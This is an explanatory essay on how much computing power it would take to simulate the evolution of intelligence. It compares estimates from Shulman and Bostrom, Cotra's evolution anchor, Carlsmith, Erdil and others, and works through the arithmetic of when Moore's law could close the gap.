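# Moore's law and the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of intelligence

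## The argument that computers could rerun evolution

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals varied, some left more offspring than others, and one lineage eventually evolved nervous systems capable of language and mathematics. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a number of computer scientists and philosophers have argued that if a process with no foresight could find a design for human-level intelligence, people should be able to find one for artificial intelligence (AI) too. In the worst case, they could copy the process by running variation and selection on simulated creatures in a computer until intelligence appears. Such an evolutionary simulation would need no theory of how intelligence works, but it would need a great deal of computing.

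In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to work out how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of intelligence. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not supply enough for a straightforward simulation. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential gain in computing.

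### From flying machines to a formal argument

The idea is about as old as AI. Turing (1950) wanted a way to program a thinking machine without writing out an adult mind. He proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, altering it, and seeing whether the altered version learned better. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages" and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably already fast enough.

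A quarter of a century later, Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, thought computers were still not fast enough. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) blamed much of the difficulty of AI on computers that were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. He was optimistic because he reasoned that anything evolution had produced could not be impossibly difficult to design. Octopuses and squid evolved their large brains and imaging eyes independently of the vertebrates, and he describes a film in which an octopus works out how to uncork a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. He compared the situation with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. Flight is extremely hard with a weak engine, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered aircraft, but Moravec wrote that "with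 enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine crude designs once they get off the ground.

Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to run one brain in real time. He based his million-fold shortfall on vision. He estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the day, took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his estimate for the whole brain had risen from 10^12 (a trillion) operations per second in the 1970s to 10^14 by the 1990s. Evolution produced an enormous number of brains before ours, and none of his figures include the computing power needed to simulate that trial and error.

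*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the computer files of Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, raised early doubts about this argument. It responds to another essay in which Moravec made much the same case. Its writer saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. The writer added that most of evolution's two billion years had apparently gone into the lower levels, perhaps even into single cells before sex evolved, which bears directly on how much of evolution a simulation would have to repeat.

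A later essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, considers a stronger objection to the comparison with flight. A sceptic might have argued that because evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, engineers might have to breed flying machines in the same way, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers did not have to do this, and the essay's historical data favour a forecaster who simply tracked the power-to-weight ratio of engines. Intelligence might still be different, and evidence about aeroplanes cannot rule that out.

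In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, then we can do it before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, barring catastrophes or a decision to stop. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Chalmers noted that critics could resist it by arguing that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck has to deny the first premise instead. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not hardware, which made hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. An evolutionary search blurs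 that distinction, though, because it uses computing power to find algorithms.

Shulman and Bostrom saw that Chalmers's "if" covers two different arguments. One, the argument from problem difficulty, is that if blind search could produce intelligence, the problem cannot be very hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman described evolution's success as an upper bound on the difficulty and said that engineers might find the problem much easier, since human civilisation found fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission relatively easy and evolution did not. But the step from "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers" relies on optimism about engineers that must be justified separately, and anyone with enough of that optimism doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

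The argument from evolutionary algorithms makes no such appeal to ingenuity. It takes the breeder of crashing aeroplanes at his word and supposes that people will have to do it evolution's way. In paraphrase it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the search that natural selection carried out in our ancestry.

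Therefore, before long, people will be able to get some of evolution's results by running evolutionary algorithms, human-level intelligence among them.

The argument assumes that the evolution of intelligence was "non-hard". This means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to brains like ours, so most planets with life also end up with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a world in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence. The two are hard to tell apart, because any civilisation that asks the question must be on a planet where intelligence did evolve. If Earth was lucky, a computer could still repeat the search in principle, but it would have to simulate a vast number of planets to be reasonably sure of one success. Anyone who doubts the "non-hard" premise should therefore expect the search to need more computing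 power, and the whole argument depends on whether computers will soon match the search power of natural selection.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, accepted part of this. He pointed out that artificial evolution need not replay the whole history of life, since any sufficiently similar process that produces an intelligent system would do, and that process might take a very different route. But the worries about complexity and luck persuaded him to give the evolutionary argument a "secondary role", behind the argument that people will one day be able to emulate a human brain.

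### How an evolutionary algorithm works

In *The Basics*, Miikkulainen (2026) explains the procedure to students. The computer starts with a population of random candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function, the test used to choose which variants reproduce. It keeps the best as parents and makes new candidates by copying them with random changes (mutation) or by combining parts of several parents (recombination). It then scores the new candidates and repeats the process.

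A simple example shows why selection needs far fewer trials than random guessing. Suppose a program has to find a secret twenty-digit number, using a test that shows only how many digits of a guess are correct. There are 10^20 possible numbers, too many to try one by one. The program instead starts with a random guess, copies it, replaces one randomly chosen digit of the copy with a random digit, and keeps the copy unless it scores worse. When ten digits are still wrong, each copy has a one-in-twenty chance of being an improvement, because half of the changes fall on a wrong digit and a tenth of those make it correct. The last digit takes longest, since each copy has only a 1-in-200 chance of fixing it. A random guess starts with about eighteen wrong digits, and the expected number of tests to correct them all is roughly 700.

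The search is shorter only because the test gives partial credit. If the test reported only whether the complete number was right or wrong, a guess with nineteen correct digits would score the same as one with none, selection could not favor closer guesses, and the program would again have to search 10^20 possibilities. The "non-hard" premise is that intelligence resembles the first version of the game, in which partly correct guesses get credit.

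Every step in the toy case takes little computation. Suppose instead that the digits describe the wiring of a simulated animal, and that its score is how well it learns to find food in one simulated day. Changing a digit still takes almost no computation, but testing the change means running the animal's brain for 86,400 simulated seconds. If each of those seconds takes a hundred million arithmetical operations, a single test takes almost 10^13, and the program must run a test for every candidate in every generation. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that a test for intelligence would plausibly have to include the development of a brain, its learning and its thinking. The computation needed for the search is therefore approximately the number of tests multiplied by the computation needed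 for each test.

Engineers who use these algorithms meet the same problem on a small scale, and often replace a slow test with a quick approximation. *Green Optimization* (2026) cites a project on the energy costs of a methanol process in which such a substitute cut optimisation time by 99% compared with physics-based models, so the slow models must have taken up nearly all of the original running time. Producing variation can also take substantial computing. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, makes its mutations by calling a large language model, and each call adds to the computing required. Its testing time is easy to predict because every evaluator has a fixed time limit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that total testing time rises in direct proportion to the number of calls to the language model.

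### Units and the gap formula

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a rate. Older texts, including Shulman and Bostrom's, write the rate as FLOPS, which can cause confusion. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rate needed for an evolutionary simulation therefore depends on how long it is allowed to run. Spreading a one-year simulation over ten years cuts the required rate to a tenth, but the total FLOP stays the same.

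The quantities are so large and uncertain that it is easier to work with their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is seven orders of magnitude more than 10^18. Multiplying the quantities means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting.

Moore's law is stated in doublings, and a tenfold increase takes about 3.32 of them (the logarithm of 10 to base 2). Doubling every two years therefore gives a tenfold increase every 6.6 years, or about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, while doubling every eighteen months gives one every five years. Shulman and Bostrom used 6.7 years, their figure for the recent progress of commodity computers, which is very close to the textbook two-year doubling.

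The waiting time follows from one line of arithmetic, with every quantity on top expressed as a power of ten:

**years = (requirement + additions − savings − computing available) ÷ (orders of magnitude gained per year)**

The requirement is the amount of computation equivalent to evolution's own search. Additions cover what that count leaves out, such as the simulated surroundings or the extra planets needed in case of bad luck. Savings are the computation that a well-designed search could avoid repeating. The top line as a whole is the compute gap, and if it is zero or less, enough computing power already exists.

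In an invented example with a requirement of 40, additions of 2, savings of 7 and 25 available, the gap is 10 orders of magnitude, which a two-year doubling closes in 66 years. Either raising the savings to 12 or having computing power double every year cuts the wait to 33 years. At the two-year pace, an error of one order of magnitude in any term of the numerator shifts the answer by 6.6 years, whereas an error in the growth rate scales the entire wait. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, so if progress slows partway, each period needs its own calculation.

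At the pace Shulman and Bostrom use, computing power grows by fifteen orders of magnitude in a century. Their conclusion therefore implies that the gap in 2012 was more than fifteen orders of magnitude, before counting any additions or savings.

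## How much computation evolution performed

The requirement in that formula is hard to estimate because natural selection did not perform arithmetic operations that could be counted. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and computing, notes in its guide to one of the estimates that it is unclear how to count evolutionary computation or compare it with a chip's operations. People usually pick some natural activity that resembles computation, then estimate how much of it has occurred since a chosen starting date and how many FLOP a computer would need to match it. Most of them pick the activity of nervous systems.

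### Counting the world's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began by excluding organisms without nervous systems, which are the great majority of living things. There are 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today, but only about 10^19 insects, and before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people. The reason for the exclusion is that engineers would arguably have to search only for the design of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Computers run on electricity, so programmers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although a large part of natural selection may have gone into developing them.

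If testing a creature's intelligence means running its brain, a bee takes far more computation to test than a gnat, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They started with insects because insects dominate animal life on land, where ants alone make up perhaps 15 to 20% of animal biomass. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny aquatic crustaceans called copepods, for a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Humans hardly affect this total, since the whole human population before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

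The next input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second of simulated time. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents that make a neuron fire, takes 1.2 million. Multicompartmental models, which simulate many small segments of each neuron separately, add another three to four orders of magnitude. A model that treats groups of neurons as units could take two to three orders of magnitude less than the simple model.

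Finally, Shulman and Bostrom wanted to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so the simulation must run a billion times faster than real time. The computer's required speed is 10^25 neurons, times the FLOP/s per neuron, times 10^9. Multiplying that speed by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
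|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom reported a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the least demanding neuron model they mention gives a lower end of 10^34, not 10^31. Reaching 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second. They don't explain the discrepancy, and it is probably an error. Bostrom repeated the range in *Superintelligence* (2014).

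The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer they knew of, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. The bottom of the published range, 10^31, is fifteen orders of magnitude higher, and a century of progress at the rate they use supplies 14.9, so the conclusion is only just true there. With the corrected figure, the gap is eighteen orders of magnitude and takes about 120 years to close.

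Shulman and Bostrom are also slightly inconsistent about units. Their figures are speeds for a machine that has one year to finish the computation, but later in the paper they describe the same range as a total, the number of neural computations performed in our evolutionary past. Reading 10^31 to 10^44 as a total understates the requirement by seven and a half orders of magnitude. The last column of the table is the one to compare with other estimates.

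The figure of 10^19 insects comes from a 1952 source, and the calculation assumes that this population held for a billion years, although insects have existed for less than half that time. The fruit-fly brain used in the calculation is also on the large side. These choices probably make the neuron count too high by about an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the least and most computationally demanding neuron models.

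### Cotra's evolution anchor

The other widely used figure is 10^41 FLOP, from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimates when someone could afford the computation to train it. Cotra based her guesses about how much computation that would take on several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, which is all the computation that animal brains have performed, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

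She multiplied a length of time by an average rate. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the rate, she looked at both ends of the animal kingdom. Estimates of the number of nematodes (a phylum of mostly tiny worms) run from 10^20 to 10^22. She took 10^21 and assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. The laboratory nematode *C. elegans* has roughly 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, so this allows a little more than one operation per synapse per second. Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s. At the other end, seven billion people with brains that perform 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24, which is almost as much. But there were far fewer people for nearly all of the period,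 whereas the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. She concluded that the "average ancestor" was something like a nematode, with 10^21 alive at any time, and so:

**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP**

"Ancestor" is a loose term here, since living nematodes are not our ancestors and 10^21 is the number of nematodes of every species. Like Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra counted roughly the whole animal kingdom, most of which was not evolving towards humans. If only the populations on the direct line to humans matter, both figures are far too high.

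Cotra wrote that she had not looked into these inputs very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them. She put a very wide distribution around the result, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. She thought 10^41 might be too low because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She also thought people could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations, but she did not lower the figure to reflect this. She called that choice an easy "fudge" to make up for what she had left out.

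Cotra's total is 3.5 orders of magnitude below the 3 × 10^44 FLOP that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give for simple neurons. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which makes it possible to trace the whole difference:

- **Number of neurons.** 10^21 nematodes have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, against 10^25 in the 2012 estimate. This accounts for 1.5 orders.
- **Computation per neuron.** 10,000 FLOP/s shared among 302 neurons is 33 each, against 1,000. This accounts for another 1.5.
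- **Time.** 10^16 seconds is a little over 300 million years, against a billion. This accounts for the last 0.5, and slightly more than half of it is Cotra's rounding.

The second of these is more about whether computation per neuron differs between animals than about how much detail a simulation needs. A nematode neuron has about 25 synapses, while a human neuron has thousands. If the work of a neuron depends mainly on the signals it receives, a worm's neuron should need less computation than a person's. Shulman and Bostrom use a fixed amount per neuron, which doesn't account for this difference.

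The bottom of the corrected 2012 range, 3 × 10^41, is close to Cotra's figure mostly by coincidence. It uses over thirty times as many neurons as Cotra's estimate, but a model so coarse that each neuron takes between one and ten operations per second.

### How much computation a neuron needs

The best evidence for choosing among neuron models comes from work on the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can, given the right software. After consulting more than thirty experts, he found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Cotra's figure for the human brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s.

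The range comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. The rate at which signals arrive at each synapse is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several older estimates assumed an average of that order, but energy limits the average rate. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that the brain's energy supply lets neurons in the cortex fire only about 0.16 times a second on average, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or one FLOP.

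Several things could push the number up:

- The effect of a signal rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher budgeted 40 FLOP per signal to capture this.
- The branches of a neuron may combine their inputs in complicated ways. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, allowed a thousand calculations per signal for that.
- The simulation might have to update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a signal has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second before counting the FLOP in each one.

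The third depends on whether the hardware can skip inactive synapses, not on biology. Carlsmith regarded it as an engineering problem.

Beyond this, the answer depends on how much of the cell the model must include. Carlsmith reports estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, which also supplied the 2012 paper's figures for computation per neuron. They range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Attendees of a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the requirement to be between 10^18 and 10^25, though people who attend such workshops are not a random sample. Carlsmith's own range is near the low end. He argues that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right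 can leave out most of the chemistry. Some of the experts he consulted agreed with his range and others were more sceptical, and he warned that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers.

Carlsmith checked this against other methods. One scales up from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, to the whole brain. Moravec used this method to reach 10^14, but Carlsmith gave it less weight because the retina may not be typical. Another method uses the brain's power supply of 20 watts, at which the laws of thermodynamics allow at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. This limit rules out the most extreme figures for what the brain itself computes, but doesn't help to choose among the lower ones.

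Dividing Carlsmith's range by 10^11 neurons gives 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. The simple model in the 2012 estimate falls inside this range, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model is at the top of it. If every neuron needed the most detailed multicompartmental model, a human brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that more than this is needed. With the group models, a human brain would take 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below his lowest figure. For 10^25 neurons over a billion years, his range gives a total of 3 × 10^43 to 3 × 10^47 FLOP, which narrows the uncertainty from ten orders of magnitude to four. The lower half of this range seems more likely, since most of those neurons belong to small animals, whose neurons may have fewer synapses than ours.

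Cotra's estimate for a nematode is consistent with Carlsmith's for the human brain. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses implies 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse, and Cotra's estimate implies 1.3.

Carlsmith's answer applies only partly to simulating evolution. He estimated how much computation would be enough to run a brain, so the minimum could be lower. His figures also cover only running an existing brain, whereas an evolutionary simulation may have to grow each brain from its genes.

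### Estimates from energy

A different approach ignores neurons and asks how much computation the energy reaching the Earth could have paid for. The forecaster Ege Erdil proposed it in a set of notes that Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, summarise and extend. His starting point is the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can cost. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates it back into space. At the 3 kelvin of deep space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy could pay for 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four rough deductions:

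- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes two to three orders of magnitude.
- Real physical systems work far above the Landauer limit, which removes four to five.
- Most of the energy goes into things other than evolution, which removes two to three.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and not 3, and the limit rises in proportion to temperature, which removes two.

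The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

This method starts from the amount of sunlight, which is known accurately, so it doesn't require guessing how many worms or trilobites were alive in the Cambrian. The later steps, which deduct for inefficiency, unused energy and the size of a FLOP, are less certain. They lower the ceiling by some nine orders of magnitude, to 10^45, and without them it would rule out very little. The 10^45 figure is therefore a judgement about how efficiently life computes.

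Erdil's bound of 10^45 is also on the computation evolution performed, which is slightly different from the computation needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself did. Erdil's bound can therefore be lower than the 4 × 10^47 FLOP that the 2012 inputs give for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons without contradicting it, because a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation has to calculate electrical currents that simply flow in a real neuron.

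Erdil's deduction for inefficiency is the one most open to dispute. *Life's Energy and Information* cites V. G. Gorshkov's estimate that all life together processes 10^35 bits per second, which he based on the energy captured by photosynthesis and the assumption that organisms compute at the maximum possible efficiency. Over a billion years this comes to 3 × 10^51 bits. Applying Erdil's allowances for inefficiency and for the number of bits in a FLOP reduces this to between 3 × 10^43 and 3 × 10^45 FLOP, which is consistent with Erdil's own result, so the two estimates differ mainly over efficiency. *Life's Energy and Information* also cites work suggesting that protein synthesis operates fairly close to the Landauer limit. If that were true of life's information processing in general, most of Erdil's deduction of four to five orders of magnitude would disappear, and his total would rise to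 around 10^49 or 10^50 FLOP. However, protein synthesis is very different from neural signalling, and the answer also depends on what counts as a calculation.

In a two-month project for a 2023 mentorship programme, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the amount of computation a human performs per joule. They reasoned that a joule in a human brain yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight falling on the Earth, most of which never reaches a living thing. Converting the Earth's energy to computation at the brain's rate should therefore give an upper bound. They repeated the calculation for the whole human body, which produces fewer FLOP per joule because muscles and other organs use most of the energy. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 at the body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses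 are much lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37 respectively.

These numbers call for some caution, because the method as described gives a much higher result. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above their upper bound. Removing the two to three orders that Erdil allowed for unused energy still leaves at least 10^44. The spreadsheet behind their results must therefore include further reductions of several orders, and the bounds depend on those reductions being right. The approach also depends on neuroscience, because it uses Carlsmith's estimate of what a brain computes. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the bound moves by the same factor. Ahuja and Schmidt were themselves wary of the conversion and doubted that FLOP are a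 suitable unit for evolution at all.

### An estimate from DNA

Given Cotra's worry about DNA, one could also count operations on DNA. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) used measurements of biomass, cell mass and genome size to estimate that Earth holds 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA, the "letters" of the genetic code, give or take about two-thirds. They then treated the living world as a parallel computer. Its storage is the DNA, and its processing speed is the rate at which cells transcribe that DNA, or copy it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. The copying machinery processes about 30 letters a second. If cells were transcribing all the DNA on Earth at once, the biosphere would perform about 10^39 nucleotide operations per second.

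Cells never have all their genes active at once. Even in a well-fed population of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, only about a quarter of the genes are active at a time, and the share in the wild is probably much smaller. Landenmark and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate this share for life as a whole, so their figure is a potential speed rather than an actual one.

Continued for a billion years, this rate would come to 5 × 10^55 operations, at least ten orders of magnitude more than Cotra's total, Erdil's or the simple-neuron figure. Very little of this has to do with brains. Plants hold about two-thirds of the DNA and prokaryotes most of the rest, while animals have less than 1%. The operations are also not FLOP, because copying a letter is a chemical step that does not multiply or add anything. They are mostly routine maintenance, since cells transcribe their genes all day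 to stay alive, but new variants for selection to act on arise only when organisms reproduce.

Going by the DNA figure, a simulation would need far more computation if it had to include what happens inside cells. *C. elegans* has about a thousand cells, each with two copies of a 100-million-letter genome. If all of that DNA were active, one worm would perform 6 × 10^12 nucleotide operations per second, hundreds of millions of times the 10^4 FLOP/s that Cotra allowed for its nervous system. Her suspicion that DNA could account for most of the computation for small animals is therefore correct if the simulation has to include gene activity. Carlsmith's argument about signals is a reason to think that it doesn't, at least once an animal has grown.

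Of these estimates, only those based on neuron counts cover work that an evolutionary simulation would have to do. Their totals, 10^41 and 3 × 10^44 FLOP, are therefore the most useful estimates of the computation required, though they exclude simulating the animals' surroundings. The table gives every estimate as a total, which for all life and for DNA means the rate multiplied by a billion years.

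| Estimate | What it measures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, all neuron models (low end corrected) | The same, from groups of neurons to multicompartmental models | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Cotra | Computation in 10^21 nematode-sized nervous systems for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 FLOP |
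| Erdil | Computation that the Earth's sunlight could pay for, after deductions | 10^45 FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain efficiency | Sunlight converted at the human brain's FLOP per joule, with further reductions | Best guess 9 × 10^37, upper bound 6 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body efficiency | The same, at the whole body's FLOP per joule | Best guess 2 × 10^37, upper bound 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
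| Gorshkov | Bits that all life could process if it were perfectly efficient | 3 × 10^51 bits |
| Landenmark and colleagues | Letters copied if cells transcribed all DNA continuously | 5 × 10^55 nucleotide operations |

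## What the brain count leaves out: surroundings, bodies and luck

The totals of 10^41 and 3 × 10^44 FLOP cover only the computation needed to run brains. Simulated brains also need bodies and surroundings to sense, and one run of evolution on one planet might end without producing intelligence. Both problems increase the numerator of the gap formula.

### A world for the neurons to respond to

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that a computer cannot work out what a neuron does without knowing which signals reach it, and those depend on the animal's surroundings. He compared this with training AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. Sempere did not know how large a world evolution would need. At the low end he suggested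 the video game Minecraft, whose recommended hardware performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end he suggested a whole planet, simulated in as much detail as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere. For the atmosphere alone, he cited a £1.2 billion supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Ahuja and Schmidt converted examples like these into totals by assuming that the hardware runs for a billion years, which they rounded to 10^16 seconds. The Minecraft machine would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. For the atmosphere, they used an older computer, the Earth Simulator, and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is too high, because the Earth Simulator can simulate a day of weather in 25 minutes, so a billion simulated years would take only about 10^28 FLOP. Sempere's newer supercomputer would perform 2 × 10^33 FLOP if it ran for the full billion years. All these figures are far smaller than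 10^41.

However, nothing could evolve in either world. The Minecraft machine serves a single player, and a weather model divides the air into blocks kilometres wide that contain nothing to eat or escape from. The opposite extreme is to simulate every atom. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose roughly estimated the computing this would take, allowing one FLOP per atom per second. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment, give 10^44 atoms. Simulating them for 10^16 seconds takes 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one FLOP per atom far too low, since atoms affect one another, and the factor of a million arbitrary. That factor is also too small for a whole planet, because the atmosphere alone contains about twice as many atoms.

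One commenter on Sempere's post asked how detailed a simulated world could be before it took as much computation as the brains. Cotra estimates that the animals' brains perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total. Another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would provide almost 10^12 FLOP/s for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, more than Minecraft needs, and would raise the total by only 40%. But if simulating each nematode's surroundings required a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, the surroundings would take ten million times as much computation as the brains.

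| Simulated world | Total (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude added to 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft machine | 5 × 10^27 | 0 |
| The atmosphere, on the Earth Simulator | 4 × 10^29 | 0 |
| Almost 10^12 FLOP/s for each ten-metre square | 4 × 10^40 | 0.1 |
| 10^11 FLOP/s for each nematode | 10^48 | 7 |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^60 | 19 |

The graphics card makes such a difference because the animals' nervous systems are so small. Its 10^11 FLOP/s is negligible beside a human brain's 10^15, but a nematode's nervous system performs only 10^4. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much and would have given a card only to each human-sized creature. Sempere answered that objects move from one square to the next, so keeping the world consistent would take extra work. The commenter agreed that communication delays alone might make the simulation take decades, however many FLOP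 were available.

### The coarsest world that would do

Natural selection depends only on which animals leave offspring. If a simulation treats a rock as a solid lump and the same animals still survive, simulating the rock's atoms adds nothing. The simulation therefore needs only enough detail for cleverer animals to do better, and the table shows how much the required computation depends on where that threshold lies.

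Nobody has found a simplified world that is known to be enough for intelligence to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for one. They considered simulating only the detail our ancestors could sense, but microorganisms influenced human evolution without anyone perceiving them. They gave up partly because a smaller world with fewer animals would defeat the purpose of the estimate. The evolutionary argument persuades people because evolution is known to have produced intelligence once. There is no such evidence for a simplified world, so anyone who relies on one is guessing that it would work too.

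Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. They suggested an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning more than quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. AI programs already worked in very abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and simple tournament games. Shulman and Bostrom also considered giving the creatures robot bodies, so that no surroundings would have to be simulated. But the physical world cannot be sped up, so repeating the important developments might take millions of years.

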